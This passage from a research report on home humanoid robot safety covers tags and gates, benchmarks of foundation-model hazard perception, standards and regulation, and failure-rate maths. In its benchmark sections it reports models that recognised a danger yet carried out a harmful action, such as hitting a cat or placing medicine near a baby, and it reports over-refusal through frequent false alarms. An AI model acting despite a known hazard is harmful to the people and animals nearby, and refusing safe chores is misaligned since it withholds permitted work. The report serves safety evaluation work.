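An imperfect measure can still be useful. If the gate is shut 95% of the time and the robot's cameras detect 99% of the children who get past it, only one attempt in 2,000 ends with an undetected child near the robot. This assumes the two failures are independent, which they may not be. During a party, for example, guests might leave the gate open and also block the cameras' view.

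Care homes suit this strategy better than private homes because they have staff, an employer responsible for safety, and often a supervised entrance. At the Taiwanese home, a security guard gave each visitor a numbered badge with a tag in it and collected the badge when they left. New buildings could have sensors in the ceilings, switches on the doors, and a laundry room where a robot works alone. These measures don't solve the problem of a robot that has to touch residents to help them.

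The hardware is fairly cheap. Miguel Cruz, Figeys and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy Indoor Positioning and Smart Home Technologies for Assessing and Monitoring Frailty*, used nine UWB anchors to cover a hospital suite laid out like a small home. Anchors cost about €120 each and tags €100 to €150, so equipping such a home and a family of four would cost roughly €1,500 to €1,700, about a tenth of the price of a NEO. This estimate excludes installation. Ordinary positioning equipment is also not safety-rated.

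Showing that the arrangement works could cost much more. Hodge and colleagues estimate that a proper guarantee for a safety-critical task would take 16,369 test runs of each configuration. Nobody will run that many tests in every kitchen, so a maker would have to test a standard kit and hope that real homes resemble the test site.

Tags also create a record of people's lives. Lee, Chu and colleagues could tell from a tag on one resident's wheelchair that she usually woke at about 5:37, napped before noon and went to bed around eight. The home also used tags to check whether nursing assistants were making their rounds. A robot needs only the current distance to each person, so a careful maker could process the signals inside the home and delete them at once. The agent strategy isn't clearly better for privacy, because a robot that relies on perception carries cameras from room to room. *In-Home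 Positioning for Remote Home Health Monitoring in Older Adults*, a systematic review, found two good studies reporting that people accepted being tracked, while others reported poor usability or worries about intrusive devices.

Upkeep is the hardest part to arrange. Even for alarm pendants, which are much simpler than a house full of anchors, *Beyond Adoption* describes support from a care team, an equipment supplier and a network of relatives or neighbours. Users paid about £25 for installation, then £4.50 a week (£234 a year). A robot maker could include a yearly inspection in its subscription, but the family would still have to charge the tags, shut the gates, and call the installer when they moved the furniture.

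## How well do foundation-model robots recognise and avoid danger?

A family that doesn't want to charge tags and shut gates has to rely on the robot's own perception and judgement. Several research groups tested both in 2026. The best models now recognise most household dangers when asked about them, but are much less dependable when controlling a robot.

### What learned perception adds

Unlike a laser scanner, a vision model can tell a crouching child from a chair, because it has learned what both look like from a vast number of images. A robot with such a model could dust right beside the chair but keep well away from the child.

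Learned perception can also predict movement. Speed and separation monitoring normally assumes that anyone nearby might walk straight at the robot. A model that has learned how people move might predict that somebody carrying a basket towards the stairs will keep going, so the robot can pass behind them. A model might also predict an accident. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model identifies a risk of electric shock in a scene and calculates that the last moment to intervene is at 3.5 seconds. Predictions will probably be least reliable for toddlers, who often change direction for no visible reason.

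Foundation models have the biggest advantage with semantic hazards, which depend on what an object is. A scanner detects a bottle of bleach and a bottle of milk as the same obstacle. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text, can read the label and has learned from its training data that bleach is poisonous.

A VLM can act as a robot's planner. It uses camera images to choose the next step, such as "pick up the object at this point", but it can't move the robot's joints by itself, so other software carries the step out. That software may be a VLA, which outputs the movements directly. Some of the tests below cover VLM planners and others cover VLAs, and the two fail in different ways.

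### Noticing, planning and carrying out

*EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks, using the example of a robot told to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. The robot must first notice the blender and recognise that water makes it dangerous. It must then plan to move the blender to the worktop before wiping, and carry out that plan without dropping the blender or knocking a glass off the worktop.

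Many tests do not separate recognising danger from avoiding it. Questions about pictures measure only whether a robot notices a hazard. If a test counts finished chores, a robot can get full marks for wiping the sink with the blender still in it. A robot too clumsy to pick up the sponge will also look safe, because it never gets far enough to cause an accident.

*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice hazards in still images, without using a robot. It used software to edit hazards into photographs of real rooms, such as a metal bowl in a microwave that an imagined robot is about to switch on. The test had 512 hazardous scenes and 272 safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87% of the hazardous scenes but described the right hazard in only 61%. OpenAI's much older GPT-4o mini flagged 88%, but it also flagged 55% of the safe scenes, so its warnings did little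 to distinguish hazardous scenes from safe ones.

Lu and colleagues trained a model, HomeGuard, to look first at the object the robot will handle, then at the things around it, and then judge the risk. The larger version flagged 91% of the hazards, described 75% correctly, and flagged 13% of the safe scenes. HomeGuard had an advantage on this test because its training images came from the same editing process as the test images. On MSSBench, a test by another group, Gemini 3 Pro identified more of the risks than HomeGuard (86% against 78%) and raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

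HomeGuard also takes about ten seconds per judgement. This is fast enough to check a chore before the robot starts, but too slow to react to a toddler crossing the kitchen while the robot is working.

Lu and colleagues added HomeGuard's warnings to a VLM planner in IS-Bench, which raised the share of tasks it completed from 61% to 74% and the share it completed safely from 30% to 46%. Even with the warnings, more than a third of the completed tasks involved a safety violation, which the completion rate alone does not show.

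### Models that know the risk and act anyway

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that noticing a hazard is not enough. The paper uses 91 hazardous scenes built around a simulated robot arm on a kitchen table, along with 12 similar scenes in which nothing is at risk. In one hazardous scene, the robot is told to close the microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them all.

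Twelve VLMs were tested in two ways. In one, they only answered whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. In the other, they controlled the arm, and the simulator recorded whether the dangerous situation occurred. Eight VLAs controlled the same arm. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused while controlling the arm | Caused harm | Completed the harmless tasks |
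|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (VLM) | 93% | 72% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (VLM) | 88% | 72% | 24% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (VLM) | 89% | 57% | 39% | 86% |
| Kimi K3 (VLM) | 88% | 7% | 67% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (VLM) | 93% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Not asked | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| π0.5 with extra training on harmless tasks (VLA) | Not asked | 0% | 35% | 39% |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. Qwen3-VL caused almost no harm, but only because it could hardly do anything. Gemini 4 Argon is far more impressive because it completed nearly all the harmless tasks and refused most of the dangerous ones, but it still caused harm in about one hazardous episode in four.

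GPT-6 Astra correctly identified closing the microwave near the cat as risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat but still hit it while closing the door. Chang and colleagues sorted the harmful episodes using the short explanations that the VLMs wrote after each action. In 49% of the episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of recognizing a danger, for example when it used a baby as a landmark for where to put an object. In 16%, including the one with the cat, it recognized a danger and went ahead. In the remaining 9%, it misidentified what was in the picture. Explanations written after the fact are an imperfect record of why a model acted, but these suggest that better image recognition alone would prevent few of the accidents.

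The strongest models were good at avoiding immediate injuries. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in any scene involving burns, collisions or electricity, but it caused harm in 75% of the poisoning scenes, where the robot had to put medicine or a cleaning product beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten. In one case, it planned to avoid hitting a baby but put medicine next to the baby, overlooking what the child might do with the bottle. This kind of mistake is especially worrying in a home because the injury could happen long after the robot has left the room.

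The overall harm rate isn't an injury rate. Poisoning scenes make up more than a quarter of the test, and a closed medicine bottle beside a plate is a much milder hazard than a hand in a flame. Chang and colleagues also didn't mention safety in the models' instructions and set their reasoning effort to low. A robot maker could mention safety and raise the reasoning effort, although telling the models to write down some reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Adding a sentence to remind the models that people, babies and animals in the images were living beings reduced the average harm rate from 37% to 30%. That is a large effect for one sentence, and it suggests that the models' caution depends on details of wording that families wouldn't see.

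### When a more capable robot is more dangerous

A more basic problem is that the recordings VLAs learn to imitate rarely show a robot declining to do something. In Chang and colleagues' test, extra training on harmless tasks doubled the share of those tasks that π0.5 completed, but also nearly doubled the harm it caused.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates a robot's judgement from its clumsiness by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that needs almost the same movements. The robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the dangerous one. If it completes the safe task but not the dangerous one, the difference comes from its judgement, since clumsiness would have affected both.

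Researchers trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, using only safe tasks, and tested them on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, a VLA called π0 was completing 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. The 33% figure understates the problem, because π0 reached the point where harm was about to happen in 61% of the dangerous attempts. In many of these, it then failed for another reason, such as dropping the object.

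Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a real Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for hazards. They ran 100 trials of each instruction. The robot completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones. It completed 89% of the safe handovers to the mannequin and 82% of the dangerous ones.

The problem was surprisingly easy to reduce. Chen and colleagues trained the robot on equal numbers of ordinary examples and generated refusals, in which it starts towards the task and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 40% to 0.4%, and the robot remained about as good at safe tasks. This is the most encouraging result in any of the tests. However, the refusal examples came from the same collection of scenarios as the test, so the robot may have learned which instructions to refuse without learning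 why they are dangerous. In simulation, most remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

### Finished, but not safely

A robot can also do a sensible chore in a dangerous way. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded how robots behaved during two popular simulated tests of robot skill. They counted an attempt as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, or tilted something it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. They applied each rule only where it made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

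One study tested 24 VLAs and similar models. On simple tabletop tasks, 15 of the models succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successes were unsafe, depending on the model. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks, at 82%, while GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed 43%, but only about half of each model's attempts were safe.

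Some of these violations would matter little. A robot that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm endangers nobody. Simulators are also poor at calculating the force of brief impacts. In one task, taking an object out of a drawer and putting it on the counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a rule, which may be due more to the task or the rule than to the robots. But a contact of 200 newtons would be serious if somebody's hand were between the robot and the cupboard, since the clamping limit for a hand is 140 newtons. The simulated scenes contained no people, so the test doesn't show whether the robots would have avoided the hand.

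Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial with a real arm, checking for only two kinds of violation. Four of the arm's 26 successful attempts were unsafe. As in *HazardArena*, training helped. When they trained π0.5 to prefer the safe attempt in pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, the share of safe attempts on one set of tabletop tasks rose from 85% to an average of 91%, with almost no drop in the success rate.

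### Google DeepMind's results

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM planner that processes continuous video, chooses the steps and passes them to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear, and that it improved significantly on the previous version, ER 1.6, in detecting people and following safety instructions. These are the right skills to test, but a successful stop shows only that the function can work, and a family would also need to know how often the system misses someone.

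Hansen and Xu's figures for other skills give some idea of how precise ER 2 is. The model correctly identified the moment when something important happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, 91% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. In that time, a cup can overflow and a walking adult covers 1.5 metres. The model correctly judged which of five stages a task had reached 57% of the time.

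The company has also begun to test judgement separately from task success. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Refusing alone would be a poor solution, because a robot that asks a good question can often finish the chore.

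In November, Google DeepMind followed this with a new VLA. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) says the company designed it for unstructured environments, which would include homes. The company reported a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That is a good result for a learned robot, but it doesn't show how many of the successes were safe.

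Google DeepMind describes having robots stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for its planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this would rule out household tasks such as carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler.

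### How perception fails in a home

The tests above are easier than a real home in at least one respect. In Chang and colleagues' scenes, every hazard is visible to the main camera from the start, whereas in a real home a toddler may be sitting behind the open dishwasher door. Lu and colleagues leave hidden objects and moving people to future work. A robot could assume somebody is in every hidden space, as some factory systems do, but a kitchen has so many hidden spaces that the robot would barely move.

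People in unusual poses are harder to recognize because they are rarer in training images. Someone lying under a blanket on the floor after a fall may look like a heap of laundry. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated baby lying on its back on a table. Until they told the VLMs that everything in the images was real, the models often called the baby a doll and continued the task. The mistake is understandable, since a baby on a kitchen table is unusual and the simulated one didn't look fully real. Still, a robot should treat anything that might be a baby as one, because babies do lie in odd places.

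Glass and steam can keep hazards out of the sensor data that the model receives. Many depth cameras project infrared light and measure what comes back. Most of this light passes through clear glass, so the robot may detect the wall behind a glass door but not the door. Steam scatters light and can hide a child's hand beside a boiling pot. More training can make a model more cautious around steam, but the robot needs another view or another kind of sensor to detect the hand.

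Distribution shift between homes means that a robot can work well in one kitchen and badly in the next. Chang and colleagues found that even a small change can have this effect. When they tested several VLAs on tasks from the models' own training, π0.5 completed all 20 attempts and π0 completed 18. On similar harmless tasks at the same table, but with mostly unfamiliar objects, π0.5 completed 19% and π0 none. These versions had learned at most 40 short tasks, so a model with broader training should cope better. Still, a robot's record in its maker's test homes may not predict how it will behave in other homes.

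A robot can also miss a danger if it forgets what it saw earlier. Suppose it sees a parent take a pan off the stove, leaves to fetch the laundry, and comes back five minutes later. The burner no longer glows but is still hot enough to scorch a towel. A model that acts only on its latest images cannot detect this. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that a robot's estimate of risk should account for what has already happened and how uncertain the robot is. If neither its cameras nor its memory can settle a question that matters for safety, it should look from another angle, make a small, limited test, or ask. The survey adds that asking causes delay and burdens people. If a robot asked about every pan, people would soon ignore its questions.

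Refusing harmless tasks is also a nuisance, and it becomes a safety problem if the family starts to override the robot. Dangerous requests are rare, so most warnings from even a fairly accurate model will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 chores are dangerous. With HomeGuard's error rates on its own test, the robot would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 130 of the 990 safe ones, so about 14 of every 15 warnings would be false. False alarms may be concentrated in particular chores. When Chen and colleagues used a VLM to judge tasks for a VLA, the VLM caught every fire hazard but flagged a third of the safe tasks in the same category, so a robot with this judge might be no use for cooking.

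Hostile instructions or images can make a robot controlled by a learned model behave unsafely, so surveys such as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treat deliberate manipulation separately from accidents.

### From 100 mistakes to injuries

Most of the 100 mistakes a day in Rachman and colleagues' example, 1% of 10,000 movements, would be harmless, such as dropping a sock or missing the handle of a drawer. To estimate the number of injuries, we also need to know what share of the mistakes could hurt someone nearby, and how often anyone is nearby:

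$$\text{injuries per year} = 365 \times N \times e \times h \times p$$

Here $N$ is the number of movements a day, $e$ is the error rate, $h$ is the share of errors that would injure a person within reach, and $p$ is the probability that somebody is within reach at the time. The value of $h$ depends heavily on the robot's body and its chores, and none of the benchmarks measures it. Suppose that one error in 1,000 could injure someone, and that someone is within reach a tenth of the time. The robot would then cause

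$$365 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 3.7$$

injuries a year in a single home. Even if most of them were bruises, no family would accept that.

For better software alone to reduce injuries to one a year among 1,000 such robots, it would have to cut the error rate from one movement in 100 to one in 365,000, or about one mistake every five weeks.

But because the factors multiply, the maker doesn't have to rely on the software alone. If a light, slow, padded body made $h$ a hundred times smaller, and running the robot mostly in empty rooms made $p$ ten times smaller, the same 99% robot would cause about four injuries a year per 1,000 homes. Those reductions are also guesses, but the calculation is a strong argument for combining the two strategies.

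The formula treats mistakes as random, which is a serious weakness. A robot that drops one cup in 100 will do so at unpredictable times, but one that doesn't recognise the danger of putting medicine within a baby's reach may do it every time somebody asks. This mistake might not count towards the 1%, because the robot placed the bottle as planned.

### Are the models improving fast enough?

Optimists reply that any list of failures will soon be out of date, because the models are improving quickly and a maker can send a fix to every robot it has sold in one update. Stair gates can't be improved this way, since each family has to learn to shut its own. Expectations have changed. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in our daily lives within five to ten years, but three years ago would have said they would probably not arrive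 in Tan's lifetime.

There is good evidence that VLMs are improving. In SafeAgentBench, a test from December 2024, even the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous tasks, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. In Chang and colleagues' test, less than two years later, the two best models refused about 90% of the tasks whose original instructions made the danger obvious. The tests differ in many ways, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When only the image showed the danger, though, the same two models refused just 55% to 57% of the tasks.

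Home robots may use smaller models instead of the best ones, because smaller models are cheaper and faster. They are also often less safe. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, caused harm in 63% of the hazardous episodes, compared with 39% for Astra. But cheaper models aren't always less safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also cheap, caused harm in 31%.

The evidence for VLAs is weaker. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, π0.5 was safe in 51% of its attempts, compared with 44% for its predecessor, π0. In the tabletop tests, the two were almost equal. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 was safe in 72% of its attempts at the same tabletop tasks, down from 78% for N1.6. If a company sent out an update like that, every robot that received it would become slightly less safe, and families would have no easy way to notice.

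The largest improvements came when researchers trained the models specifically for safety, as Chen and colleagues did with refusals and Fan and colleagues did with safer movements. Neither method needed a breakthrough, so VLAs may become much safer quite soon if companies make it a goal. But the kitchen results suggest that robots won't automatically become safer as they get better at chores.

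## What do standards and laws require, and can learned perception meet it?

Companies are more likely to train their robots for safety if a standard or a law requires it. Experts from companies, laboratories and governments write standards, and laws often leave the technical detail to them. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but a company that ignores one may have trouble getting insurance or defending itself in court.

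### Standards for home robots

ISO 10218 excludes household robots. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers them and applies to three types of machine: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. A humanoid that folds laundry would be a mobile servant robot. ISO confirmed the standard in 2020, so it remains current, although it long predates vision-language-action models.

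A revision is nearly finished. In 2024 ISO circulated a full draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which also covers robots in shops, hotels and other workplaces outside industry. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds some on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. The draft excludes robot vacuums and mowers because they have their own standards. But it covers a robot with several uses if at least one is within its scope, so it would cover a humanoid that both vacuums and folds towels. ISO lists the final version as awaiting formal approval, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September 2026 that it was still unpublished.

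For most hazards, the 2024 draft follows the usual order of risk reduction. The hazards listed in ISO's table of contents include collisions, hot surfaces, falling over with a load, and "autonomous decisions and actions". Other clauses cover the control system, including how the robot stops and restarts, where it may go, how fast it moves, how hard it pushes and what it can sense. Most of the requirements therefore apply to the robot's body and control system. The manufacturer and the supplier must meet them, whereas in a factory the integrator and the employer do much of the safety work.

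The draft also relies on factory data from ISO 13855, the source of the walking speeds used to place light curtains and scanners. A footnote requires makers to consider whether such figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", but the draft leaves makers to find better figures themselves.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards cover appliances such as kettles and washing machines, is drafting a separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft for comment in January 2026 as *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). Appliance standards mostly deal with hardware hazards such as electric shock, overheating and moving parts. A laboratory typically tests only a sample or two, which works for kettles because a kettle behaves the same way in every kitchen. A robot that passed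 such a test could still fail to detect a child in a kitchen that differs from the test setting.

Neither standard is specifically about robots that balance. ISO has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, for machines that could become unstable without power. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the draft to workplaces that keep the public out, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. In a warehouse with trained adults, a humanoid may therefore have to meet a specialised standard on falling, but only a more general one in a home with a toddler. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does have clauses on power failure and on instability during travel, under load and in a collision.

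ISO is also developing *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which covers requirements common to industrial and service robots. It assumes that people of any age or ability may use a service robot, which is the right starting point for homes, but it was only a working draft in April 2026.

### Europe and "self-evolving" safety components

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It lets makers of most machines assess their own products, but requires an independent body to take part in assessing a short list of riskier ones. The list includes safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

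If a company sells a humanoid that relies on a learned model as the safety function that stops it for a child, an outside body may have to examine the model. If the company instead relies on a laser scanner and a force limit, and uses the model only for chores, it can probably assess the robot itself. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep learned models out of their safety functions. This may be good for safety if the scanner and the force limit are enough by themselves, but it doesn't address the risk that the model puts medicine beside a baby, which no safety function covers.

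How many home robots need an outside assessment on this ground depends on what "self-evolving" means. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, counts any model that learned its behaviour before sale, even if nothing changes afterwards. One could argue instead that a home robot's behaviour doesn't evolve, because its model usually stays fixed between updates. Under that narrower reading, very few home robots would need the assessment. The broader reading makes more sense as safety policy, since a fixed model can also overlook a child.

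The regulation also may not cover home humanoids, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Legislators presumably had appliances like washing machines in mind, but a maker could argue that the exclusion also applies to a robot that does laundry and has Wi-Fi.

The requirements for AI in machinery are also changing. The EU's AI Act has strict rules for high-risk systems, which would have applied directly to AI safety components in machines. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.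 Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these include the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and its articles on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Trade unionists object to the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Parents of a child hurt by a home robot would have the same difficulty finding the cause, and a legal requirement to keep logs would help them.

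The gap is narrower than Ståhl and Romani's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests. EUROGIP points out that the machinery law's general health and safety requirements still apply, and that makers may use standards written for the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. But this leaves each maker to decide how good its robots' perception has to be.

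### The United States and China

American buyers will be among the first to receive a home humanoid, and the United States regulates consumer products mainly after something goes wrong. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company can sell most products without government approval. If it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. The commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would reduce the risk enough and most companies are likely to follow it. Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* notes that many robot safety guidelines are voluntary in the United States, although companies have incentives to follow them.

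The threat of recalls and lawsuits encourages companies to be careful, but it works best when injuries are easy to connect to a defect, and a single family may not be able to tell a defect from bad luck. The Act doesn't require a maker to measure how often its robot overlooks a child before delivering it. Until enough accidents reveal a problem, much of the burden is on the user, who has to supervise the robot and follow the manual.

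China may soon have mandatory standards for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing nine and invited comments from 3 to 9 December (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The proposals don't yet contain limits or tests. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics.

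The ethics standard would apply to robots in home care and childcare. It would require them to identify themselves as robots, get consent before intimate contact and carry a tamper-proof identifier so investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident. The identifier and the data recording would help investigators explain accidents like the one in Xiangyang, where the girl's mother says the family never received the robot's log. None of the nine titles is about perception, though the mechanical or whole-machine standard could still include a requirement to detect people. A draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026).

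| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a home humanoid? | Where most of the burden falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Current, voluntary | Yes | Body and control system |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft awaiting approval | Yes, once published | Body and control system, including sensing |
| IEC 63682 | Draft | Probably | Probably the body, as for other appliances |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Committee draft | No | Body, in a space closed to the public |
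| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, unless it counts as a household appliance | The maker chooses, but learned perception may need outside assessment |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | In force | Yes | User, until a defect comes to light |
| China's nine standards | Proposed | Yes, in China | Body and data |

None of these rules requires a household to put up gates or wear tags, and none yet specifies how often a robot may fail to detect a person. The closest thing to such a limit is the performance level.

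### What a performance level means in numbers

ISO 13849-1 defines each performance level by a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to work when somebody needs it. The last two columns of the table show how much testing it would take to demonstrate each level by observation alone, based on the calculation explained below.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running 4 hours a day |
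|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 7.5 days |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 75 days |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 250 days |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 750 days |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 7,500 days |

At level d, the function has at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that runs for four hours a day would take nearly 700 years to run that long. A million such robots would together have up to four dangerous failures a day. Most would injure nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if the function is needed while it isn't working.

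ISO 13849-1 has a chart for finding the required performance level from the severity of the injury, the exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding the hazard. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has its own version, which replaces exposure with the probability of occurrence.

For a robot that regularly carries hot oil around a toddler, the chart requires level e, the strictest, because the injury would be serious, the exposure frequent and escape unlikely. If the child were rarely nearby, it would require level d. If the maker changed the chore or the robot's body so that any injury would be slight, it would require only level c, even with frequent exposure. The permitted failure rate at c is 30 times that at e. An assessor can therefore accept less reliable perception if the robot's body is safer or the room is emptier.

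### Three million hours without a failure

If failures happen at random, a company needs about $3/\lambda$ test hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour. The earlier estimate of how little a clean safety record proves used the same rule, with robots in place of hours. For level d, $\lambda$ is 10⁻⁶, so the company needs about 3 million hours. A thousand robots working four hours a day would take 750 days, a little over two years, to reach that total.

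A thousand robots is a large test fleet. The International Federation of Robotics reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, mostly for commercial use, as cited in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

A robot that meets level d can also easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total to reach the same confidence, which would take nearly 1,200 days. To have a good chance of passing the first time, the robot would need a failure rate of about a tenth of the limit.

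A company can't release the robots and wait for accidents, but it could run the learned model in the background while a person or an ordinary safety sensor protects the family, and record each time the model would have failed to stop the arm. To identify those failures, the company would need an independent way of knowing when someone was there, which is difficult if that method has blind spots too.

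The level also has to be converted into an error rate that a model can be tested against. Suppose people come within reach of the robot ten times an hour. To stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the model can miss at most one approach in ten million. A model that detects 99% of approaches would fail once every ten hours, which is 100,000 times too often.

A camera gives the model several chances to notice each person, but the model's mistakes aren't independent. If it takes a child under a blanket for laundry in one image, it will probably do the same in the next forty. If the mistakes were independent, a model that misses a person in 1% of images would have a one in 100 million chance of missing them in four images in a row, which take less than half a second at ten images a second. With ten approaches an hour, that would be one failure in 10 million hours, on the border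 between levels d and e. Assuming independence would therefore let a fairly mediocre detector pass.

Staged tests could provide the numbers faster. To show a miss rate below one in ten million, a company would need about 30 million staged approaches without a miss. One test rig with a moving mannequin, running one approach every ten seconds, day and night, would need nine and a half years. A hundred rigs would need 35 days, which a large company could afford. But if the rigs use only 20 mannequins in ten rooms, the result is strong evidence about those mannequins and rooms and very weak evidence about the child under the blanket. Simulation can add variety cheaply, but it helps only to the extent that the simulated children look and move like real ones.

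### Failing with nothing broken

Engineers calculate a gate switch's performance level instead of testing the switch for 3 million hours. The calculation uses the reliability of the parts, whether a second channel can take over when the first fails, and how many faults the system detects by itself. Relay manufacturers know roughly how many operations a relay lasts because they have tested and sold so many. The failure bands therefore describe parts that wear out or break.

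Software doesn't wear out, so ISO 13849-1 treats it differently from hardware. The standard requires engineers to follow a strict process of specifying what the program must do, checking its design and testing it against the specification. This works well for a short program that stops an arm when a switch opens, but badly for a large learned model. Nobody can review billions of numbers the way they review code, or write a complete specification of what a child looks like.

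The computer running the model can still meet level d, because it is made of parts with known failure rates. A company could truthfully advertise a certified safety computer in a robot whose model fails to detect children. The claim would mean only that the computer runs the model correctly, or stops the robot when it can't.

Semantic hazards are even harder to fit into this scheme. If a gate opens and the arm keeps moving, the safety function has clearly failed. It is less clear whether a robot has failed if it puts medicine on a low table while no child is in the room. Someone has to define the dangerous outcome before anyone can count how often it happens.

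Car engineers have met a similar problem with driver assistance. A camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian because of low sun. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that come from the limits of a system's performance or from foreseeable misuse, rather than from a fault. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger a dangerous mistake, then improve the system or restrict where people may use it. They must also search for unknown dangerous conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

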